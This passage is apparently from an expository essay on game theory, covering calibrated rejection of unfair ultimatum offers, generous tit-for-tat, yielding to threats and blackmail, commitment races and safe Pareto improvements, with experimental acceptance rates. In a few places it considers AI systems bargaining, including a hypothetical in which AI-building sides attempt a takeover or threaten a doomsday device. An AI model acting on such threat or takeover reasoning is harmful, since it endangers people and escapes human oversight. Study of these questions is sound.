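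When a fair deal is still available after a rejection, the responder has to refuse every unfair offer. This is the hard cut-off again, but here the responder loses nothing if a fair offer follows. The cut-off fails with an offerer who believes that $6 is fair and never comes down to $5.

Delay usually costs something. Suppose the $10 shrinks to $9 by the second round, so an even split gives each side $4.50. The responder can now accept a demand of $6 up to a third of the time without making it profitable, but has no reason to accept it at all, since the offer is only $4 and waiting brings $4.50. Calibrated rejection costs the responder money only when the offer is between $4.50 and $5. In that range, the prospect of a second round forces the responder to reject more often, but each rejection costs much less. For an offer of $4.60, the limit on acceptance is 0.5/0.9, or 56%, and each rejection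 costs the responder ten cents instead of the whole $4.60.

Other remedies in the same discussion are meant to make one rejection final. If someone makes an offer before hearing the responder's policy, the responder can turn it down, explain the policy and add that the next rejection will end the talks. Or the responder can refuse all early offers, make counteroffers that give themselves more than a fair share, and randomise only when the other side has stopped improving its terms. Both lower V to the disagreement payoff before the responder randomises, but only if the offerer believes that the talks will really end. An offerer who thinks there is an even chance of a fair deal later has a V of $2.50, and expects $5.42 from demanding $6 if the responder accepts 83% of the time.

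Nobody in the discussion had a good answer for offers that improve for an honest reason. After a rejection, a seller might try another buyer, find that the alternative is worse than expected, and come back with a lower price. Either side might also learn more about the car's value. The responder usually can't tell these offers from ones that improve only because the first offer was greedy, so refusing to reopen the talks loses honest deals, and always reopening them encourages people to start with a greedy offer.

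Under the formula, a responder could compromise by agreeing to reopen the talks half the time and accepting the original $6 demand less than 71% of the time, instead of less than 83%. If the offerer always returned with an even split, opening with the $6 demand would then earn them less on average than offering an even split from the start. However, the responder would still turn away half of the offerers who came back for good reasons.

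### When the offerer can ask someone else

Another responder can also raise the continuation value. Suppose the offerer has one deal to make, demands $6 from one responder and, if that fails, demands $6 from a second with the same policy. If each accepts 83% of the time, at least one of them accepts 97% of the time, and the offerer expects $5.83. To bring this below $5, the chance that both refuse must be greater than one in six. Each must therefore refuse more than 41% of the time, which limits the acceptance rate to about 59%. With more responders, the limit falls quickly:

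| Responders the offerer can ask | Limit for each, for a demand of $6 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 30% |
| 10 | 16% |

These limits apply to an offerer who sticks to the same demand, like a shop with a fixed price. If the offerer can make the second responder a fair offer, V is $5, and the first responder can't deter the demand while accepting it with any positive probability. If the second responder accepts everything, V is higher, and the first responder's share isn't worth offering even if they refuse the demand every time.

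Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* warns about this in a note on the other side's costs and opportunities. A seller might respond to an unfairly low price by agreeing to sell only half as many paperclips. This doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the same terms from another seller and end up with the full number for less money.

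A responder in this position may also be wrong about what is fair. When two responders compete for one deal, the Shapley value gives the offerer $6.67 and each responder $1.67. By that standard, a demand of $6 is generous and the responder should always accept it. Someone who still considers $5 fair has to explain why the offerer should get no credit for having a choice of partners.

### When the responder can't see the demand clearly

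Calibrated rejection also requires the responder to know how much the offerer is demanding. A regulator may have only a month of emissions data to guess how much a new factory will pollute, and a government may not know whether buildings on a disputed island are for military use. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, models such conflicts as an ultimatum game with two changes. The responder sees only a noisy signal of the demand, and the offerer can demand more than the whole surplus, which would leave the responder worse off than with no deal.

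In this model the responder can't commit to a policy in advance. Translated to the $10 game, the result is that the offerer demands exactly $10 whenever the responder accepts at all. If the demand were $9, the responder would gain by accepting regardless of the signal, so the offerer could safely ask for more. At $10 the responder is indifferent, and can accept when the signal is low and reject when it is high. Some rejections are unavoidable, because an offerer who was never rejected would demand $11.

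The number of lost deals depends on the noise. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10, the responder accepts 38% of the time in the best equilibrium. That rises to 70% with a standard deviation of $5 and to about 95% with $1. Talking doesn't help, since every offerer would claim to be asking for little.

A responder who can commit does much better. Suppose the standard deviation is $1 and the responder is known to accept whenever the demand looks lower than $6.26. A higher demand earns the offerer more if accepted but is more likely to be rejected, and the offerer does best by demanding $5. The responder accepts that demand 90% of the time, so each side expects about $4.48. Without commitment, the offerer would expect about $9.50 and the responder nothing. But the responder can no longer promise to accept every fair offer, since one in ten will look too high.

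Repetition can substitute for commitment if both sides see the same signal. Wolitzky describes an equilibrium in which the offerer makes a moderate demand and the responder rejects whenever the signal crosses an agreed threshold. If the responder accepts despite a crossing, both switch to permanent conflict, so the responder has a reason to reject. With patient players and informative enough signals, this can support almost any division of the surplus.

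If only the responder sees the signal, the offerer can't tell whether the responder has tolerated an aggressive claim. Wolitzky proves that deterrence then fails if both sides base their strategies on shared history and the responder also uses the current signal. The offerer either demands everything or faces certain rejection. Wolitzky concludes that someone who wants to deter aggressive claims can gain by committing to publish what they know, and gives the example of firms and governments that hide break-ins by hackers.

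The outlook is worse if a single rejection starts a conflict that never ends. Even a small chance of rejection in each round adds up, and Wolitzky shows that the probability of conflict approaches 100% as the rounds go on. The chance of rejection can't fade to zero over time, because an offerer who expected that would demand as much as possible.

Wolitzky also lets the two sides take turns making demands, so a player whose offer is rejected can wait for a counteroffer and has a positive expected payoff from continuing to bargain. In the best and worst equilibria of a certain simple type, each player does better when their own demands are clear and the other side's are unclear. Wolitzky suggests that a firm might benefit from skilled lawyers who write its offers and a chief executive who is too busy to study the replies.

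### Forgiving people you will meet again

People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish unfairness later, without destroying the current deal. The standard model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat, which won two computer tournaments organised by Robert Axelrod, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

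Tit-for-tat has the same problem with honest mistakes as a hard cut-off. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and so on. If accidental defections and accidental cooperation are equally common, each player averages only 2.25 points a round in the long run, however rare the accidents are.

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after a defection. This probability has to be low enough to make defecting unprofitable. A player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − q, in which case the defector gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss, 3(1 − q), is greater than the gain of 2 only if q is below one third.

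Constant defection sets a looser limit here. A player who always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This is less than 3 as long as q is below one half. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the general formula to Molander. If T is the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for the lone cooperator, the maximum forgiveness is the smaller of

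(2R − S − T) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

The second ratio is the break-even formula with R as the fair payoff, T as the demand and P as the result of a refusal. The first ratio is needed because a player can defect once and then make peace.

Someone who always defects still does better than a generous player. At a forgiveness rate of one third, the defector averages 2.33 a round and the generous player 0.67. But the defector could have averaged 3 by cooperating, just as an offerer who demands $9 can get more than the responder on average and still get less than they would have by offering an even split.

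Núñez Rodríguez and Neves also describe an earlier computer experiment that started with 99 random strategies and one that was almost tit-for-tat. Strategies with higher payoffs became more common. At first the one closest to constant defection spread, then near-tit-for-tat replaced it, and in the end a strategy that forgave about a third of defections took over. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves prove that in their simplified version, with only constant defection, near-tit-for-tat and a generous strategy, the generous one can drive out the other two if it isn't too forgiving, depending on how common each strategy is at the start.

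Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, study a wider class called partner strategies. A player with a partner strategy is never the first to defect, and the other player can do no better than to cooperate fully. In their main example, a player who cooperates gives up c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. If a partner forgives a defection with probability q, defecting once saves c but lowers the chance of receiving b in the next round by 1 − q. Defecting therefore brings no gain as long as q is at most 1 − c/b. If b is three times c, a partner can forgive up to two-thirds of defections.

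With a longer memory, the player can spread the punishment over several rounds. If the player counts the other player's defections over the last n rounds, each defection must lower the player's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). With a benefit of three times the cost and a memory of two rounds, the player can cooperate five times in six after one recent defection and two times in three after two. In simulations, Glynatsi and colleagues found that evolution strongly favoured partner strategies. A longer memory raised the rate of cooperation when players considered the order of past moves, but not when they only counted them.

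*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* studies players who have several relationships at once, where what happens in one can affect how they behave in another. The more this happens, and the more neighbours each player has, the less forgiving cooperators can be if they want to keep out a player who always defects.

Generous tit-for-tat is not necessarily the best strategy in every group. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. A limit on forgiveness protects against players who adapt to it, but many tournament players don't adapt.

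### Yielding to threats without encouraging them

A threat gives the responder the same choice as an unfair offer, except that refusing can leave both sides much worse off than before. In Samin's game of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, so tossing a coin to decide who goes straight gives each a fair payoff of 2 on average. A driver can swerve up to about 97% of the time against someone who insists on going straight without giving that person more than the fair payoff on average.

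If one driver swerves 97% of the time, an opponent who insists on going straight expects 1.85, slightly less than the fair 2. The first driver expects −3.97. Against this opponent, always swerving would lose only 1 but would give everyone a reason to go straight, and never swerving would lose 100 each time.

The worse a crash would be, the less often a driver has to refuse to swerve in order to deter threats. If a crash did 1,000 in damage to each driver, the limit on swerving would be 99.7%. The expected damage would be almost the same, at about 3 per encounter, because a crash would be ten times as bad but only about a tenth as likely. Setting the limit requires knowing how bad a crash would be for the other driver. If the damage to them would be only 10, the limit is 80%, and threatening someone who still swerves 97% of the time is profitable. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about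 the other side's payoffs to refuse all threats, which could be very damaging in Chicken.

Blackmail has a similar structure. In an example from *Explanation of Game of Chicken by comparing it to Prisoners Dilemma*, both sides get 0 if there is no blackmail. If the victim gives in, the victim loses 2 and the blackmailer gains 1. If the victim refuses, both lose 10. The blackmailer's fair payoff is 0, so the victim can give in up to (0 + 10)/(1 + 10), or about 91%, of the time. At 90%, the blackmailer loses 0.1 on average and would have done better to leave the victim alone.

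That rate assumes that the blackmailer gains nothing by carrying out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that doing so can make others fear the blackmailer and make later threats more believable. If this reputation were worth 8 to the blackmailer, a refusal would leave them only 2 worse off overall, and the victim could give in no more than two thirds of the time. The victim's reputation matters too, since giving in encourages other people to try extortion. In ordinary bargaining, by contrast, striking a good deal with one person doesn't encourage others to do harm.

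If the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out the threat, the limit falls to zero, and only a victim who never gives in can remove the incentive. If the blackmailer would gain from carrying it out, even that doesn't work, because the blackmailer has reason to act whether or not the victim refuses. A commenter on Samin's post gave the example of a lender who says that a borrower must pay the mortgage or lose the house. Suppose the lender can recover $150,000 by repossessing the house and nothing by letting the borrower stay without paying. The lender would repossess it even if nobody responded to warnings, so a borrower who ignores the warning to discourage threats loses the house.

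The borrower can still bargain. If the house is worth more to the borrower than the lender could get for it, both may gain from a new repayment plan. Repossession is then the disagreement point, and the borrower can apply the usual formula to the lender's proposals.

*Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* distinguishes blackmail from trade by comparing the responder's options with what would have happened by default. In blackmail, both of the victim's options are worse than the default, in which the blackmailer does nothing. In trade, the default is worse for the responder than the deals on offer. According to the post, this test is hard to apply because once someone has made a threat, the default hasn't happened and can't be inferred from the payoffs of the remaining options.

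The other side also has a reason to hide it. Bandits who demand half a farmer's wheat will say they are willing to kill the farmer and take all of it, whether or not they would risk a fight. If they would, handing over half may be the best deal available. If they are bluffing, the farmer should give in only as often as the formula allows. To choose, the farmer has to estimate what the bandits would do if threats never worked, and the bandits will try to make that estimate wrong.

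## Whether the policy can be believed and whether it invites rival commitments

A farmer might warn the bandits that anyone who demands half the wheat will sometimes get a fight instead, but they may doubt that the farmer would fight once they arrive. Calibrated rejection raises the same doubt in the $10 game. A responder refuses some $4 offers so that offerers won't make them, but refusing an offer that has already been made only costs the responder $4.

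### A Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect

A fair offer and calibrated rejection form a Nash equilibrium. The offerer gets $5 by proposing an even split, slightly less on average by demanding more, and less for certain by demanding less. The responder gets $5 by accepting the even split, and no other answer to that offer would earn more.

The policy isn't subgame perfect, because subgame perfection requires the responder to give the best answer to every offer, including those nobody makes in equilibrium. The best answer to a $4 offer, or any other offer between zero and $5, is to accept it every time.

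Before rolling the die, the responder has fairly little temptation to abandon the policy. Compared with accepting every offer, following the Arbital curve costs at most 87 cents on average, with the highest cost at offers of about $3, while a hard cut-off at $5 can cost $4.99. But once the die has come up "reject" on a $4 offer, the responder has to give up the whole $4 to follow the policy. It would help to hand the decision over before the roll, for example to a program that sends the answer automatically.

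### What reputation and binding commitments can do

Reputation gives a responder a reason to refuse an unfair offer if later offerers will hear about the refusal. Suppose someone known for refusing unfair offers gets $5 in each game, and someone known for accepting them gets $1. Refusing a $4 offer costs $4 today, and losing the reputation costs $4 in every later game, so the refusal pays if the responder expects to play more than one further game. Backward induction undermines this reason for refusing if everyone knows which game will be the last. The responder will accept anything in the last game, so a refusal in the game before it earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier game.

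A reputation for random refusals is also harder to build than one for a fixed threshold. If someone claims to refuse everything below $5 and then accepts $4, they have clearly broken their word. But a person who follows the Arbital curve accepts $4 about 83% of the time and has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of accepting sixteen such offers in a row, so observers need a long record to tell them from someone who accepts everything.

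A binding commitment makes the policy believable because the responder can't later depart from the published odds, so the offerer has to treat them as fixed. But commitment works just as well for a greedy policy, such as refusing anything below $9.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theories make refusal rational even without a contract or a reputation, but causal and evidential decision theory do not. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, the responder compares the effects of each act. Accepting $1 makes them a dollar richer, so they accept. Under evidential decision theory, they consider what each act would be evidence of. A habit of refusing low offers might be evidence that a person gets better offers, but this responder has already seen the $1 offer. Refusing it would only be evidence of a lower income, so they accept.

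Logical decision theory treats the choice as the output of a decision procedure that the offerer may have worked through beforehand. If the offerer predicted the responder's answer before deciding what to offer, the procedure affects both the offer and the reply to it. In the "updateless" versions of the theory, the responder takes both effects into account even after seeing the offer. Yudkowsky considers what happens when the two sides know each other's procedures:

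| Offerer's theory | Responder's theory | Offerer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential | Causal or evidential | $9 | $1 |
| Logical | Causal or evidential | $9 | $1 |
| Causal or evidential | Logical | $1 | $9 |
| Logical | Logical | unsettled | unsettled |

The third row shows that logical decision theory doesn't lead to fairness by itself. The responder looks for a policy that would earn $10, finds none, and then finds that refusing everything below $9 would earn $9. The offerer simulates the responder's answer to each possible offer, finds that $9 is the lowest the responder would accept, and offers it.

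When both sides reason this way, each wants the other to adapt. Yudkowsky informally suggests calibrated rejection for this case, and the offerer can also use a version of it. Against a responder who refuses anything below $9, the offerer might offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then averages $4.50, less than they would get by accepting even splits. Resisting this way is expensive for the offerer, who averages only 50 cents.

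Yudkowsky thinks people who cultivate a reputation for refusing low offers may want others to see them as this kind of reasoner rather than as usefully irrational. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees less of an advantage in the theory. A causal decision theorist who foresees the game can commit to a policy in advance, because the commitment itself causes better offers. The theories then differ mainly in cases where the responder had no chance to commit. A disposition to refuse is useful when others can observe it and respond, but DiGiovanni doubts that evolution or training would favour refusing when nobody could have taken it into account.

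### Making a random refusal checkable

An offerer sees only whether the responder refuses, not the odds behind the decision. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the manager knew the employee's published odds of staying but never saw the die roll. The employee explained that a low roll would have meant looking for another job, and saw no reason to give the company more notice than necessary.

The employee offered to "hash a seed", but the manager didn't think it necessary. A seed is a number that determines everything a random-number generator produces. A hash function turns the seed into a short code, and if the seed is long enough, nobody can feasibly work back from the code or find another seed that matches it. The employee could give the manager the code before the review, use the seed to decide whether to stay, and reveal the seed afterwards. The manager could then check that it matches the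 code and leads to the same decision. To keep the employee from picking a seed with a convenient result, the manager could add a second number after receiving the code, and the generator would use both.

This would prove what the result was, but it wouldn't make the employee act on it. Someone who drew "leave" could stay if they wanted to, although nobody would believe their next set of odds. The odds also have to be right. Suppose the employee had earned the top rating but the manager was considering an average one. The published 90% chance of staying after an average rating would deter the manager only if giving that rating increased the company's gain from employing them by less than a ninth.

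Workplace culture matters too. This employee ran a risk analytics team, and the manager was used to thinking in probabilities. A commenter warned that in most other jobs, colleagues would see the die as a nasty trick, and that the employee could permanently lose their trust.

### Why the other side might commit too

Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagined publishing a curve and hearing back that the other side had chosen to offer 20% before it knew whom it would be dealing with, and that it hoped the responder's dice would roll well. The curve can't influence an offer that has already been chosen, so the responder can only decide whether to follow through on the curve.

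An offerer who can't back down from a $9 demand will get it from any responder who simply compares $1 with nothing. This starts a commitment race, because both sides have a reason to fix their demands early and to avoid looking at each other's demands first. As DiGiovanni puts it, a bargainer who waits to find out what the other side wants loses the chance to influence it.

Calibrated rejection is meant to protect the responder from this tactic. On the Arbital curve, the responder accepts a $9 demand about 55% of the time, no matter when or how firmly the offerer committed to it. But the offerer can likewise settle on $9 without considering the responder's policy, hoping that enough responders will give in. If neither side adapts to the other, the deal fails about 45% of the time.

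Yudkowsky replied in a LessWrong discussion that committing earlier gains nothing against someone who always rejects unfair demands with the calibrated probability. He thinks commitment races only happen between agents who behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed.

Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but worried that the first powerful AI systems might not be like that. They might choose the best response to whatever others had committed to, either because their developers relied on textbook theories or because the systems picked up the habit early in training. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory and had been thinking about the problem since 2009, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Wei Dai didn't know how to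 turn that into a general decision theory, and thought the answer might be that everyone races as cleverly as they can.

Kokotajlo was more hopeful, because a greedy commitment works only if others give in, and both people and AI systems are likely to have learned or inherited defences against exploitation. Bullying opponents who have such defences wastes resources and starts fights.

### DiGiovanni's case that the situation is symmetric

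DiGiovanni calls it the "Fair Policy" to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This would solve the problem of clashing demands only if nearly everyone adopted it or other people chose their own policies as the best response to it, and DiGiovanni doubts that either would happen.

People might all adopt the policy if they all reasoned alike, but sharing a decision theory isn't enough for that, because two bargainers can still describe the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. The best way to bargain also depends on whom one expects to meet, so bargainers with different experiences may settle on different methods. AI systems could face high-stakes negotiations before they are very capable.

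A responder who uses the Fair Policy has deliberately avoided adapting to the offerer, so it would be odd for them to feel sure that the offerer will adapt to them. A commenter objected that an offerer might read the responder's source code and see that a high demand would fail, or might know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni answered that someone who commits to a high demand can make the source-code argument too, because the responder can see that commitment and adapt to it.

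Updateless reasoning doesn't remove the difficulty. If both sides refuse to be influenced by what they learn about each other's demands, they are in effect playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. Each has a reason to go straight if it expects the other to swerve, and nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible.

DiGiovanni has a related objection to the 2013 proposal in which each side lists deals that get steadily worse for both until the lists meet. Suppose an AI system called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down from a fight. Clippy may refuse to take part, because once Friendly knows that the procedure will prevent the worst conflict, it has less reason to keep its demands modest. Friendly could promise not to ask for more than it would have without the procedure. But Clippy would then have to verify how Friendly would have behaved in that situation,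 which never arose.

Much of the disagreement is about what the offerer believes when committing. Suppose an offerer commits to $9 without knowing which responder they will face. Some responders accept everything, and the rest follow one of the policies below.

| How the rest treat a $1 offer | Share who must accept everything for the $9 demand to pay |
|---|---|
| Accept 55% of the time (the Arbital curve) | more than 0.7% |
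| Accept 50% of the time | more than 11% |
| Accept 25% of the time | more than 41% |
| Always reject | more than 56% |

The gentlest policy wastes the least in a clash, but it also means that an offerer loses almost nothing by committing to a greedy split. An offerer who thinks that one responder in a hundred will accept anything would already try to keep $9 rather than split evenly. Even a very firm policy fails to deter an offerer who wrongly believes that most people give in.

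Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that a greedy commitment doesn't benefit the offerer against someone who really uses calibrated rejection, but it doesn't show that the offerer will know this in time. DiGiovanni has shown that two capable bargainers could each have good reasons for demands that turn out to be incompatible, but not that this would happen often. Greedy demands won't be the norm, in DiGiovanni's view, since more agents will accept fair ones. DiGiovanni also thinks that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, so the disagreement is about how confident to be that they will.

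### A rock marked "$9"

A rock with "$9" painted on it is the extreme case of a committed bargainer, because nothing the responder does can change the demand. If the responder can get the remaining $1 by accepting, refusing looks pointless.

Yudkowsky's answer depends on where the rock came from. Nobody should turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since it would yield the same amount whatever people's policies were. But someone who builds a robot to insist on $9 may do so because they expect others to give in. Yudkowsky would yield to such a robot no more than 55% of the time, because otherwise anyone who could rewrite their own decision procedure would turn themselves into a similar robot.

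The same reasoning applies to a company that sends a representative with no authority to change the terms. The representative can't respond to a refusal, but the company chose to send them and can choose differently next time. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) says that a refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock or to send one, so it doesn't matter whether the rock can think.

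Exploiters therefore have a reason to hide where their rocks came from. The commenter argues that hiding it would eventually be self-defeating, because responders would become suspicious of all rocks. Suppose a responder can't tell natural sources of $1 from disguised offerers who could have proposed an even split. Accepting both kinds 55% of the time loses 45 cents on average on each natural source, but makes the disguise unprofitable. If the disguised offerers then switch to fair offers, this policy earns more than accepting everything only if they make up at least about a tenth of the total.

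The 2025 post began more optimistically, arguing that nobody has to rush because bargainers can think for as long as they like before looking at each other's commitments. They would then choose demands likely to fit together, along with rules that limit the damage if the demands conflict. Suppose two sides each commit to taking 51% of a pie. Each allows the other at most 49%, minus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose 6% of the pie over a 2% overlap. A greedier demand would lead to a much larger loss. Under the same rules, if one side committed to 70% and the other still committed to 51%, the first would end up with 28% and the second with 9%.

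Three days after giving this solution a 75% chance of working, the post's author found a possibly fatal flaw. A bargainer could add an exception for rocks and yield to anyone who became one without knowing about the exception. This improves the bargainer's results against such rocks and can't encourage more of them, since they didn't know about it. But then becoming a rock benefits those who do it without knowing that it will, and the race can start again. The author still thought that the rules for small overlaps might prevent a disaster.

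The commenter partly answers this by arguing that even someone who can't simulate the responder in detail may be able to guess the simple principles behind the responder's choices, including a willingness to make exceptions. In that case, the exception does encourage rocks. Neither of them worked out how often such guesses would be right.

### Whether refusing an unfair offer is a threat

Offerers might also ignore the responder's policy on principle. Many people who favour calibrated rejection also say that nobody should give in to threats. In July 2026, someone on LessWrong pointed out that the two ideas seem to conflict. A responder who says "less than $5 and we both get nothing" promises to leave both sides worse off, purely to change what the offerer does. If this is a threat, an offerer who never gives in to threats should still ask for $9.

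One test for separating blackmail from trade compares each outcome with the default. In the $10 game, the offerer gets nothing if there is no deal, so a refusal leaves them no worse off and isn't blackmail by this test. But by the same test, a responder who refuses anything below $8 isn't blackmailing the offerer either. An offerer could also argue that the default is for the responder to take any money on offer, which would make the refusal a loss of $9. People in the discussion recognised that the answer depends on which default is chosen, and nobody had a formal method for choosing one.

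Others wanted to distinguish threats from legitimate consequences. Telling a burglar that you will call the police isn't a threat in the objectionable sense, because most people accept this as the proper response. Insisting on $5 could be legitimate for the same reason, while insisting on $9 would be trying to take more than a fair share. This distinction matches how calibrated rejection works, but it relies on a shared idea of fairness that the payoffs alone don't provide.

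Another participant was willing to call both demands threats and thought threats could be useful. If a responder insists on $8, the offerer can agree just rarely enough that the responder doesn't gain by insisting. On this view, the label doesn't matter, because the right response depends on the size of the demand and on what the other side expects to gain.

The label matters in practice if the two sides apply it differently. An offerer who considers a $5 minimum extortion and insists on $9 loses as many deals as one who sincerely believes $9 is fair.

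### Making a clash less destructive

Bargainers who can't be sure of avoiding a clash may be able to make it less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider people who send representatives to bargain for them. They ask whether these people can change the representatives' instructions without leaving anyone worse off than under the original ones, however the representatives play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

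DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for applying this to AI systems. In one example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Both may therefore commit before finding out that their demands clash. Each could promise to back down in that case, but then the other could safely demand more.

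A safe Pareto improvement can leave the demands alone and change what happens when they clash. For example, the two sides could simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. Or one side could give its successor a surrogate goal, an extra thing to care about. If the successor gives in slightly more readily to threats against this goal than to threats against what the original agent values, others have a reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead. Carrying out a threat then does less real damage.

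The agenda also describes "renegotiation", with an example about which values to build into a future AI system. One side demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Under renegotiation, both sides keep these demands, but if the demands clash, each side proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. If the proposals match, both sides follow them. The outcome is still bad, but it is better for both than triggering the device, and neither has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

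Making everyone better off doesn't guarantee that each side will want to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) summarises a result about bargainers who can read each other's programs. Under certain conditions, each has a reason to choose a particular kind of program. If they all do, each is guaranteed at least as much as they would get from their least preferred efficient deal. Suppose two countries are arguing over territory worth 100, and a war would do 50 worth of damage to each. The worst efficient deal for either country gives the other all the territory and leaves it with 0. If both choose such programs, neither gets less than 0, even if their demands are incompatible.

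The method works because neither side can profit by provoking a clash. Each side adds only fallback outcomes that leave the other no better off than if it had received everything it asked for. Yudkowsky's 2013 rule for accepting unfair deals uses a similar principle.

This guarantee helps when conflict is worse than surrender. In the earlier game of Chicken, it would replace a loss of 100 with a loss of at most 1. It doesn't help in the $10 game, because a responder who surrenders completely gets zero, the same as after a rejection. Reducing the waste from rejected offers in that game requires a different method, such as a lottery between the two sides' fair splits.

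The result also depends on what the bargainers believe and can verify. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the formal version. DiGiovanni lists its main assumptions in the agenda: the sides commit independently, they can check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, and they don't expect to be punished for taking part. One of the paper's algorithms also needs repair, because it offers a fallback unconditionally, so an opponent risks little by bargaining harder.

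People may also demand more if they know a clash will do less damage, much as insured drivers may take more risks. The agenda describes two possible safeguards. "Participation independence" requires a bargainer to demand the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires a bargainer to demand what they would have demanded if they had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. Someone who always demands 60%, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether the second is necessary.

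A commenter on the LessWrong version of *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expected smart agents with logical decision theory to solve these problems without special mechanisms, and linked to the argument for giving in to threats at a calibrated rate. DiGiovanni replied that it may well be irrational to threaten someone known to follow that policy. But the other side may have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy.

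## How people and AI systems respond to unfair offers

An offerer who chooses a demand before learning the responder's policy has to guess the response from how people usually behave. Many experiments have measured how often people accept offers, and the offerer can use these rates to work out whether a greedy demand is worth making to real people.

The best-known rates in discussions of calibrated rejection are those Yudkowsky quotes in *Ultimatum Game* from Calvillo and Burgeno's *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (2015). In that study, 306 students at a Californian university each saw 20 offers to divide $10, with four offers at each whole-dollar amount from $5 down to $1. The students believed the offers came from 20 earlier participants, and a few students, chosen at random, received what their answers earned. The students then took a 17-question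 test on which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. *Ultimatum Game* also gives rates, read off a graph, for the 96 students who got at least five questions right.

| Offer | Break-even rate | All students accept | Offerer expects | High scorers accept | Offerer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
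| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Both groups reject offers of $3 or less far more often than needed to deter them. The extra rejections cost the responders money too. The students as a whole average $1.35 from a $3 offer, but would average $2.14 if they rejected it at the break-even rate.

The $4 offer comes much closer to breaking even. The students turned down 4% of even splits, so a fair offer earns the proposer $4.80 on average, which lowers the break-even acceptance rate for a $4 offer to 80%. The observed rate was 79%, but with 306 students it could easily be off by two percentage points, so the result doesn't show whether a $4 offer earns more than a fair one.

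Offering $4 to high scorers is more profitable than offering an even split, because they accept it about 92% of the time and the break-even rate is 82.5%. If offerers could recognise high scorers, they would offer them $4, and the high scorers would average $3.68 instead of the $4.95 they get from fair offers. In practice, an offerer would learn little from a responder's test score, since its correlation with the number of offers accepted was only 0.14.

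Yudkowsky noticed that people seem to give the offerer about as much, on average, as the offerer tried to give them. Someone who followed this rule exactly would accept $4 with probability 4/6, or 67%, $3 with probability 43%, $2 with 25%, and $1 with 11%. People accept $3 and $2 at close to these rates, but they accept $4 and $1 more often.

Yudkowsky also suggests that the harshness could make sense if some responders are soft and the others have to compensate. But the averages already include any soft responders in the sample, so if the firm ones were only compensating for them, the students as a whole would accept $3 offers just under 71% of the time, not 45%. A wide safety margin against offerers who overestimate the acceptance rate would explain more of the gap.

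### Other groups and larger samples

A Belgian experiment produced similar figures. In *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* (De Neys, Novitskiy and colleagues, 2011), 403 psychology students responded to ten offers, each dividing €10. They accepted 98% of even splits, 45% of €3 offers, 17% of €2 offers and 11% of €1 offers. At these rates, a proposer could expect to earn €4.90 from an even split, €3.15 from offering €3 and less than €1 from offering €1.

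That experiment didn't include €4 offers, but several others have tested offers of about 40%. *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie, 2005) reports that responders accepted them 78% of the time in its own games, about 70% in a 1991 experiment by Roth and others, and 76% in a 1998 experiment by Slonim and Roth. All three rates are below the break-even rate of 83%, though not by much.

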